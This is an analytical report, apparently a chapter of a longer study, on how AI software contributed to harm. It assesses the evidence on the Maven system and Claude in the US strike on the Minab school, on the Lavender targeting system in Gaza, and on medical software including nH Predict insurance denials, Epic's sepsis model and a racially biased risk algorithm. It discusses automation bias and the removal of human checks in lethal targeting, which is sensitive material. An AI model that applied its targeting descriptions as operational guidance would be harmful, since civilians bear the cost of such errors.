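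## Military evidence: the Minab school strike and targeting in Gaza

Few of these records are public for the American strike on the Minab school. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry by mid-October 2026, so outsiders have relied on satellite images, researchers in touch with the victims' families, and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. These sources mostly agree on the order of events but not on how much the software mattered.

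### How the school became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood on land that had once been part of the neighbouring naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The fence between them was built sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to the Pentagon's preliminary findings, reported by Defense One (2026). NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes commercial satellite images in which the walls and separate entrances appear complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

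In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the military's main target database. The people choosing targets never saw the note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

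Outdated imagery may not fully explain why the school was missed. Targeting officials used satellite imagery that was seven years old and did not show the school, according to a *New York Times* report cited by NDTV. But imagery from 2019 would have been taken about two years after the walls were finished and a year after the picture that shows the play markings. Perhaps the imagery was older than reported or not detailed enough. If the reviewers had a picture of the school and didn't recognise it as one, newer pictures alone might not have helped.

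The Pentagon was cutting the staff whose job was to protect civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon adopted a strategy in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also shrank the office that was updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, says in Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that the cuts stopped this work, and that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date. The civilian-harm team at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, shrank from ten people to one. According to The New Indian Express, nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site.

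Then diplomatic talks with Iran collapsed, and planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. The software they used to develop targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Senior commanders ignored these for "expediency", according to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders still reviewed the target and remained confident that it was a military site. It is not publicly known whether Centcom also ordered target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

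Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m. on 28 February. Teachers in Minab phoned parents to collect their children, and at 10.15 state media announced that schools would close. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that missiles hit the school at around 10.45. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number of pupils there at between 170 and 264. One father had driven his son away ten minutes before he heard the explosions. Two young relatives had turned down a lift because their own father was coming.

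American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in those first 24 hours. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the school as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that Iran does not have. The number of missiles is less certain. Bloomberg's sources say two hit the school, Just Security counts three on the compound, and the Associated Press could not establish how many struck the building.

### The death toll

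Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war, spent months checking the victims' identities using open sources. It named 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and put the full toll at between 157 and 168. The general prosecutor in Minab gave a final figure of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks that figure down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician.

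News reports differ on what Iranian state media's figure of 168 counts. The Associated Press uses it for the total number of dead, while Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, uses it for the children killed and adds 14 adults. Bloomberg's figures appear in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

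| Who counted | Dead | Children among them | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils | DeCamp |
| Airwars | 157 named, at most 168 | 123 named | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media | 168 | No figure | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Press report, March | At least 175 | "Scores" | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
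| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 | The Straits Times |

Airwars has the best evidence because it checked names one by one. Its upper limit for the total is 168, the same number state media gave, so somebody probably mistook the total for a count of children. The "at least 175" in Baker's *Kill Chain* also looks slightly too high. The strike was large enough to be a disaster by any of these counts. Even the lowest exact figure is about three times the 51 victims that the Californian and New York definitions require, though those definitions also require that a frontier model materially contributed.

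### What Maven and Claude do

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite imagery, radar, surveillance and other intelligence on one screen. An officer can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. The system can also suggest and rank targets, and help choose the munitions and fuel for a strike. Within it, Anthropic's language model, Claude, quickly scans and summarises documents (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). American policy still requires a person to select every target.

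Journalists disagree about whether either program proposed the school. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day, close to the number the military struck. Futurism, citing the *New York Times*, says more vaguely that Claude works with Maven to "identify points of interest" for intelligence officers. But a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up lists of targets, though that source has an obvious interest in saying so.

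Albergotti's sources give another reason to doubt that AI found the school. The military had known about the Revolutionary Guard compound for years, and the sources think it was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades. They say the military used AI at the time mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* likewise reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Centcom.

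These accounts conflict less if "suggesting" a target can mean picking an old entry from a list and giving it higher priority. Maven or Claude could then have recommended the school without either having originally identified it as a military site. An accurate history of the target would have to separate its listing from its selection for the first day. The public evidence suggests that people listed the school, but doesn't establish who or what selected it.

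Maven's object recognition probably has little to do with this case. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, that put its accuracy at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those results are poor, but nobody has reported that Maven misidentified an image of the school as a naval building.

### Who got the blame from March to October

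Early suspicion focused on Claude, partly because of reports that the American military had used it in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and partly because of Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth how much the military had used AI in the Iran strikes. Investigators were also checking whether AI models or other data software were to blame.

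In March, officials said the mistake in Minab was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably a common human error in wartime, according to The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. But Futurism reports that they were prepared to call the strike human error regardless of what the inquiry found about AI. "Human error" in that broad sense is little evidence about the software, since people also decide whether to buy a program and how far to trust it.

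Albergotti published the fullest case against blaming AI on 18 March, in the news outlet Semafor. His sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. Analysts had missed small changes in the images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the target database. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented it.

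This is good evidence about where the error began, but it doesn't show that the software played no part. If AI could easily have found the school, Centcom's staff might reasonably have expected their AI system to do so, and might have checked less carefully themselves. Albergotti also quotes Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's original Maven project, on the danger of relying too much on machines and "short-circuiting critical human review". Albergotti concluded that the early speculation about AI was wrong, but the inquiry was still months from finishing.

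The investigating officer gave Centcom an initial report in April. In early July, CNN's sources described the ignored warnings. Their accounts moved the blame from the analysts who had left the entry uncorrected to the commanders who had used it. Cohen then reported that the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the in-depth review that usually follows a major strike. One of his sources said the Pentagon was in "damage control". An American official said instead that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review and was taking longer because the failures went back years.

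AI again became part of the explanation in September, when Bloomberg reported on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials about the unreleased inquiry. They described a series of preventable failures. Hindustan Times summarises the main causes they gave as faulty intelligence, dated imagery and heavy dependence on AI, along with the rushed schedule and the cuts to civilian-protection staff. Some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

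Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake, according to Hindustan Times. After the strike, however, it built tools for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the tools said they had already found some anomalies, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The new tools suggest that Palantir could have built such a check earlier, but they don't show that it had told Centcom that Maven already had one.

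In the same month, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at Lamerd, where another strike killed 22 people. The mission did not need to settle AI's role to reach this conclusion. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the finding and said that only Iran had committed war crimes. Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which an army must do whether or not it keeps its target list in Maven.

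On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the inquiry's report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, but other officials said it had been nearly complete for months. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to hand over the report. By comparison, the Pentagon admitted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

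The claim that the inquiry blames "overreliance on AI" comes from people describing a document the public can't read. They may be summarising it accurately, but some of them may also prefer the blame to fall on Maven rather than on their commanders, just as Palantir prefers it to fall on the data.

### The four causal roles at Minab

No evidence made public so far suggests that Maven or Claude produced a wrong output. The military's record labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and military experts told Albergotti that a correct label would have taken it off the target list. To show a wrong output, investigators would need to find that Maven or Claude still recommended the building when they entered the correct label, or that Claude left out a mention of the school when summarising a document.

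Of the ways Maven may have contributed, failing to catch an error has the best support, because Bloomberg's sources say that some staff relied on it to catch this kind of mistake. Whether Maven or only the staff should be faulted depends on why they relied on it. If Palantir's training material or Centcom's own instructions described Maven as a check on old data, the expectation was reasonable. If officers just assumed that an AI system would notice, the fault lies mainly with them and whoever trained them.

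CNN's account of the ignored alerts complicates this. If the alerts appeared in Maven, the system caught at least part of the error by warning that the intelligence was old, and commanders overrode it. If they appeared in another program, commanders may have ignored them because they trusted Maven to deal with the problem. Published reports refer to warnings in "critical databases" and in a "target-development platform", terms too vague to establish whether the alerts appeared in Maven.

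It is plausible but unproven that AI targeting software multiplies errors. Maven did not multiply the error at Minab, since one outdated entry led to a strike on one school. But faster software lets an army act on more outdated entries in the same time. Suppose one entry in 500 describes a military site that has since become a school or a clinic. On average, an army striking 100 targets a day would hit one such site every five days, while an army striking 1,000 a day would hit two a day. This rate is invented, and nobody has published the real one. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. At one in 500, that would mean about 26 such sites, and investigators could look for them.

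Defense One goes further and treats the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check it. Like Baker's argument about speed, this doesn't explain why reviewers had missed the same error for years. The time available also depended on staffing. Twenty people working twelve hours a day for three days would have had about 43 minutes of work for each of 1,000 targets, which is enough for an internet search. Centcom has not said how many people worked on the list, and they also had other tasks for each target, such as choosing weapons.

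The administration had ordered an overwhelming first day, so planners might have struck 1,000 targets even without Maven if they had had a far larger staff, like the one they had in Iraq in 2003. If Centcom would instead have struck only a few hundred without Maven, the school's survival would have depended on its place in the target ranking, which nobody outside the military knows.

There is good evidence that the Pentagon removed checks, but not that it did so because of AI. Hegseth cut the civilian-protection teams as part of a policy of greater "lethality", and there is no public report that Maven was supposed to replace them. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. AI would be a reason for the missing checks if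 officials had cut posts before February because they expected the assistant to do the job. Without that link, the cuts support the view that the institution failed and would have failed with any software.

The Belgrade embassy bombing partly supports this view, because an outdated record passed several human reviews without any machine learning being involved. Crootof (2026) discusses Minab alongside two other mistaken American strikes, both in Afghanistan: a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 Kabul strike. The military could therefore have destroyed the school without Maven.

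The "circular reporting" in the Belgrade case also suggests how software could fail as a safeguard. If Maven took the school's label from the old database, it would have been one more check that repeated the same mistake, making people more confident in the label without giving them any new evidence. Palantir's new tools will have the same weakness unless they also draw on other sources, such as the analyst's note or an ordinary online map.

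On this evidence, AI probably contributed to the Minab strike, mainly because staff expected Maven to do a check that it did not do. How much AI contributed is unknown. There is stronger evidence that the old database entry and the decision to ignore the warnings were causes.

### Lavender

In Gaza, by contrast, the best-known allegation is that the software itself chose the wrong people. Yuval Abraham made it in *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described a machine-learning system called Lavender that scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The score depended on things like being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. At its peak, Lavender marked as many as 37,000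 people as suspected militants.

According to these officers, the army checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. It then allowed staff to adopt the lists without examining the data behind each name. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that the person was a man. The people Lavender wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who happened to have a militant's name or old phone.

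Reviewing all 37,000 names on Lavender's list at 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of full-time work. If 10% of the names were wrong, Lavender marked about 3,700 people by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a death toll. The error rate also leaves out bystanders. Abraham's sources said that the army often bombed suspects at home with their families, and that early in the war it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. So a strike on a correctly identified man could kill more civilians than a strike on someone marked by mistake.

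The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and said Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law. A database that only matches records could be rule-based automation, so the dispute is partly about whether Lavender was AI at all.

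Later reporting made the denial harder to accept in full. The *Guardian* found a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool for finding militants. It identified features shared by known members of a group and ranked other people by how closely they matched. He stressed that people made the final decisions. The recording is evidence that the unit had such a tool before the war, but not of how carefully officers checked its results once the war began.

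A *New York Times* investigation in December 2024 supported what Abraham's sources had said about bystanders. It found that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, many more than in Israel's earlier wars in Gaza. Commanders made that decision, and it would have killed many people even if every name on the list had been right.

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database of militants. That May, it listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, while Gaza's health ministry counted about 53,000 deaths. Named fighters were about 17% of that total. The military disputed the figures. They are also a poor measure of Lavender, because they cover every kind of attack and omit any fighters Israel had not identified.

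If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender fits all four causal roles better than Maven does. It produced some wrong names, and officers relied on its lists. The same scoring method was applied to tens of thousands of people, and the army dropped a check when it adopted the lists. But his sources also say the army wanted automation because it had decided to target militants of every rank in a way it had previously reserved for senior commanders. Without Lavender, it might have given up that policy, carried it out more slowly, or used a cruder list with more mistakes. The software's share of the deaths depends on which of these the army would have done.

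### One event and a repeated process

The evidence from the Minab strike includes a date, missile fragments and a list of names. Investigators know roughly how many people died, but they still have to find out what Maven did. In Gaza, former users have described what Lavender did, but nobody has published a list of the people who died because it marked them. Their deaths are dispersed harm, mixed in with tens of thousands of other deaths in the same war.

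The two cases therefore allow different kinds of analysis. At Minab, investigators could trace the school's entry through every stage and see who could have stopped it, but they can't calculate an error rate from one strike. For Lavender, they could calculate an error rate and compare it with that of analysts working by hand, but this wouldn't explain why a bomb hit a particular family's home.

Visibility has brought Minab far more official attention, including a military inquiry, a UN finding and draft laws in Congress, but it has not yet produced an agreed cause. These are the records that would help most:

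| What investigators need to know | Minab | Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| How the target was chosen | Maven's logs for the school's entry, including Claude's summaries and any ranking | Lavender's scores, its input data, and the score at which it marked someone |
| What staff expected of the software | Palantir's contract and training material, and Centcom's instructions | The order that allowed staff to adopt the lists, and the check of several hundred names |
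| What reviewers did | Each alert about old intelligence, who dismissed it and when | Time spent on each name, and how often officers rejected one |
| What would have happened otherwise | The target list planned before the rush, and error rates in earlier campaigns | Targets and error rates from the years before Lavender |
| How far the harm extends | Other sites that the military struck because of old entries | Records that connect each marked name to a strike and to the people it killed |

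The Pentagon holds most of the Minab records. Cohen's sources say that Centcom has let only a few officers see what the people involved in the strike told investigators. Donald Trump said in July that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. But the alerts and the ranking should have left timestamped entries, which would settle several open questions even if witnesses disagree.

A random sample would be enough to test the error rate reported for Lavender in Gaza. If independent investigators could thoroughly check 400 names drawn at random from Lavender's list, they could estimate an error rate of 10% to within about three percentage points. They would also need the strike records to work out how many people died because of those errors.

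## Medical evidence: insurance denials, hospital alerts and devices

Insurers and hospitals know who their patients are and can usually find out whether they are still alive, so medical software should be easier to study than targeting software. The best-known accusation concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, makes the program. UnitedHealth is the company flyingpenguin meant when it alleged that an algorithm refuses claims while patients die at home.

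### From a predicted stay to a refusal

Medicare is the US public health insurance program for people aged 65 and over. More than half of them now choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer receives a fixed payment per person and must cover the same basic care, so it keeps more money when its patients use less care. Recovery after a stroke or a fall is expensive. In 2022 the average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, while thirty days of home visits cost about $1,907.

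The insurer can refuse to pay by rejecting a request to approve the admission in advance (prior authorisation), or it can approve the admission and later send a notice that coverage is ending. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* counts nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions of all kinds in 2024.

nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. From this it estimates the length of stay and a discharge date. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's Democratic staff, describes a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019 with a predicted stay of 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day.

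One such match could be a coincidence, so naviHealth's instructions to its staff about the estimates matter. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the estate of Gene Lokken and seven other plaintiffs allege that the company wanted stays kept within 1% of the predicted days and disciplined employees who deviated. For a prediction of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours, so the target presumably applied to averages over many patients. If the allegation is true, the problem was worse than automation bias, because a care coordinator could believe that an estimate was wrong and still follow it to keep her job.

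The company denies that the program makes decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson calls it a guide to the care a patient may need and says coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Medicare's 2024 guidance allows software to help predict a length of stay as long as the decision is based on the individual patient's circumstances. The Senate staff objected that the guidance doesn't explain how to keep the prediction from influencing the person who decides.

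Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. His family had the money to pay for the care the insurer stopped covering, whereas a patient without savings would have had to go home. His case therefore documents a very large bill, but it doesn't show that the refusal shortened his life.

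### The 90% error rate

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate and that the company knows it. They infer the rate from their belief that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published better figures in June 2026. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients appealed 18% of the denials, ninety times the share in the complaint, and insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. The reversal rate was 97% for denials issued by naviHealth. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials,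 according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

An insurer that reverses almost every denial that patients appeal is plainly refusing some people care they are entitled to. But the reversals don't establish the overall error rate, because nobody rechecked the denials that patients didn't appeal. naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, or 140 out of every 1,000. If its patients appealed at the average rate, they appealed about 25 of those 140 denials and won 24. The share of denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if the other 115 were all correct, to above 99%, if they were all wrong.

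Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed can't tell us how many denials were wrongful. An older audit suggests the difference could be large. HHS OIG re-examined a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019, whether or not the patient had appealed, and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2023, by contrast, patients won more than 80% of their appeals. The audit covered every kind of care, and nursing facilities were among the most likely places to find a wrongful denial, so the rate of wrongful denials for nH Predict's patients could be well above 13%.

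Reversing a denial may not mean that the software was wrong. HHS OIG suggested that a contractor and the insurer that hired it may follow different policies or read Medicare's rules differently, TechTarget reports. In January 2023, UnitedHealthcare employees discussing their many lost appeals wanted to collect more clinical information at the start, which suggests that some denials came from incomplete requests.

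The 97% figure also doesn't measure nH Predict's main task, because it covers requests for admission, while the program mainly predicts length of stay. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate staff that the program does not decide admissions, although a company presentation from January 2022 described coordinators using it to "determine optimal" placement. Finding the program's own error rate would require comparing the days it predicted with the days patients needed, including patients who never received a denial.

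### Denial rates before and after naviHealth

The Senate staff obtained figures that insurers do not normally publish. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for medical care of all kinds hardly changed. naviHealth began managing post-hospital care for UnitedHealthcare during 2021, so 2022 was its first full year.

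| Share of admission requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, rehabilitation hospitals | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing facilities | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing facilities | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

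The ninefold rise in UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities is the strongest statistical evidence against naviHealth. Humana and CVS faced the same pandemic and the same Medicare rules, but their denial rates for these facilities stayed roughly level, so something changed inside UnitedHealthcare.

It is much less clear that nH Predict caused the rise in denials. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates also climbed steeply for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, and the company has submitted a sworn declaration that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either. Multiplying the rates by the number of requests gives about 52,000 more denials in 2022 than in 2019, about 21,000 of them at those two kinds of hospital. So 40% of the increase happened where, by the company's account, the program wasn't used. These hospitals still had the highest denial rates in June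 2024. MedCity News (2026) reports that UnitedHealth refused 66% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals that month, compared with 41% at the smaller insurers.

Humana's record also fits poorly with blaming the program for denials. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, yet in 2022 it denied nursing care half as often as UnitedHealthcare did. Its rate reached 13.5% by June 2024, according to a letter published in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, but that was seven years after it hired the contractor.

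UnitedHealthcare was adopting other software at the same time. Early in 2021 it tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. Reviews became faster and denials rose. According to the committee's minutes, denials rose because the reviews turned up evidence that reviewers had previously missed. That may be true, since a tool that finds real grounds for refusal will increase correct denials. In April the committee approved a second tool that pointed reviewers to relevant evidence and saved six to ten minutes per request. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these programs from one another, or from the effects of a decision by managers to spend less.

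It would also be wrong to count every denied stay as harm to a patient's health. Some studies have found that Medicare Advantage patients used less care after leaving hospital than patients in traditional Medicare and did as well or better, for instance by returning to hospital less often. Those studies mostly use data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare's denials increased, so they cannot show that the later denials were harmless.

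The public evidence indicates that UnitedHealthcare began to refuse far more care and that many of the refusals were wrong. Managers' pressure on staff to follow nH Predict may well have contributed to this at nursing facilities, but how much is unknown.

### What the lawsuit could establish

The plaintiffs sued in November 2023, and in February 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of their seven claims because the Medicare Act overrides them. The two remaining claims concern the insurance contract, specifically whether UnitedHealthcare kept the promise in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make claim decisions.

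In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over much of what an investigator would want, including care coordinators' performance evaluations, records of the company's internal AI Review Board, and documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment. The order covers the period from 2017, two years before the company says it first used the program, so the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after.

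The court did not require UnitedHealth to disclose nH Predict's data, rules or source code. The plaintiffs may learn what managers told staff about the program's estimates, but they can't run a patient's file through it again, which is the direct way to detect a wrong output. The court left for later in the case the question of whether anyone used nH Predict to decide coverage.

It may stay open for some time. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 10 August, said that nobody had yet testified in a deposition and that neither side had submitted arguments on whether the case could proceed as a class action. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) includes the amount that customers overpaid for their insurance as one measure of damages. The plaintiffs could win on that basis without anyone counting how many patients fell, returned to hospital or died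 after a refusal.

### The alarm that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases

Hospital software can also fail by not raising an alert. Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that can cause organ failure within hours. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model independently on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

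Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model identified 843 of these and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) was 33%. It would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one real case.

The alarm's poor performance does not show that it killed any of the 1,709. Doctors and nurses also diagnose sepsis without it, and if they ignore the model, a patient it misses is no worse off than in a hospital without the software. The model could do harm if staff were reassured by the absence of an alert, or if false alarms took up time that sicker patients needed. Even then, it would have caused a death only if earlier antibiotics would have saved the patient. Wong and colleagues measured how well the model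 predicted sepsis, but did not investigate whether its errors changed anyone's treatment.

They did estimate how much the model could have helped. Of the patients it correctly flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, which is 7% of all the sepsis cases. A later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found that the model did little better than chance at predicting sepsis before doctors had begun to suspect it. Much of its apparent skill came from signs that doctors were already acting, such as the tests they had ordered.

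The 2021 figures describe an old version of the software. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic was changing the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and was advising hospitals to adjust the model to their own patients. A hospital's results in 2026 therefore depend on which version it runs and where it sets the alert threshold.

### A harm that no patient could notice

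Patients whose insurance claims are refused at least get a letter. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Science, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found a harm that gave patients no such notice. The software ranked patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nurses and easier appointments. A patient it ranked too low never heard from the programme. To discover the mistake, she would have needed her own score, the cut-off, and everyone else's scores and medical records.

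The researchers had all of these for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital. The algorithm didn't use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, assuming that sicker people cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues used diagnoses and test results to check how ill patients were at each level of the score.

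At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less to treat than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm scored them as healthier than they were. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off. In a simulation that gave the places to the sickest patients regardless of race, their share rose to 46.5%.

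The study is unusually good evidence of causation because the researchers changed only what the algorithm predicted, while the hospital, the patients and the underlying inequality in access to care stayed the same. Working with the developer, they retrained the algorithm to predict a mixture of illness and cost instead of cost alone, which reduced the bias by 84%. The inequality was older than the software and was also a cause, but it affected the ranking of patients mostly because the algorithm had been designed to predict cost.

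The paper shows that patients lost priority, but it does not measure how this affected their health. That would depend on how many of the wrongly ranked patients would have joined a programme and how much it would have helped them. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an industry estimate that hospitals and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. At that scale, even a small increase in each person's risk of dying could add up to many deaths, but we can't calculate a death toll from the 200 million figure because the effect on risk has not been measured.

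### Colonoscopies after AI

Hartzog and Silbey's claim that people lose skills when they hand work to AI has some support from four endoscopy centres in Poland, which began using AI at the end of 2021 to find growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the colonoscopies that doctors there performed without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

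Finding adenomas in six fewer patients per hundred would be serious if the doctors' skills had really declined. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. When doctors at the same centres used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they found before the centres introduced it. Randomised trials have generally found that such tools raise detection while doctors are using them. Either the AI did not help at these centres, or changes in the patients or working conditions lowered detection both with and without it.

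Comparing doctors who received the AI with similar doctors who did not, over the same months, would help distinguish these explanations. Finding out whether anyone died would take much longer, because most adenomas never become cancer, and those that do usually take years. Deaths from growths that doctors missed in early 2022 might not appear in the records until the 2030s.

### Reports about surgical devices

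Surgical tools can injure patients immediately. In February 2026 Reuters published *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts*, an investigation that included the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The manufacturer added machine learning to the system in 2021. Before that, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. From late 2021 to November 2025 it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. Two of them had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued.

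A rise from eight reports to at least a hundred is a good reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence about the failure rate unless we know how many operations were performed. If surgeons performed 12.5 times as many operations with TruDi in the later period, a hundred reports would mean the rate did not change. The periods may also differ in length, and a lawsuit or news story can prompt hospitals to report events they would otherwise have ignored.

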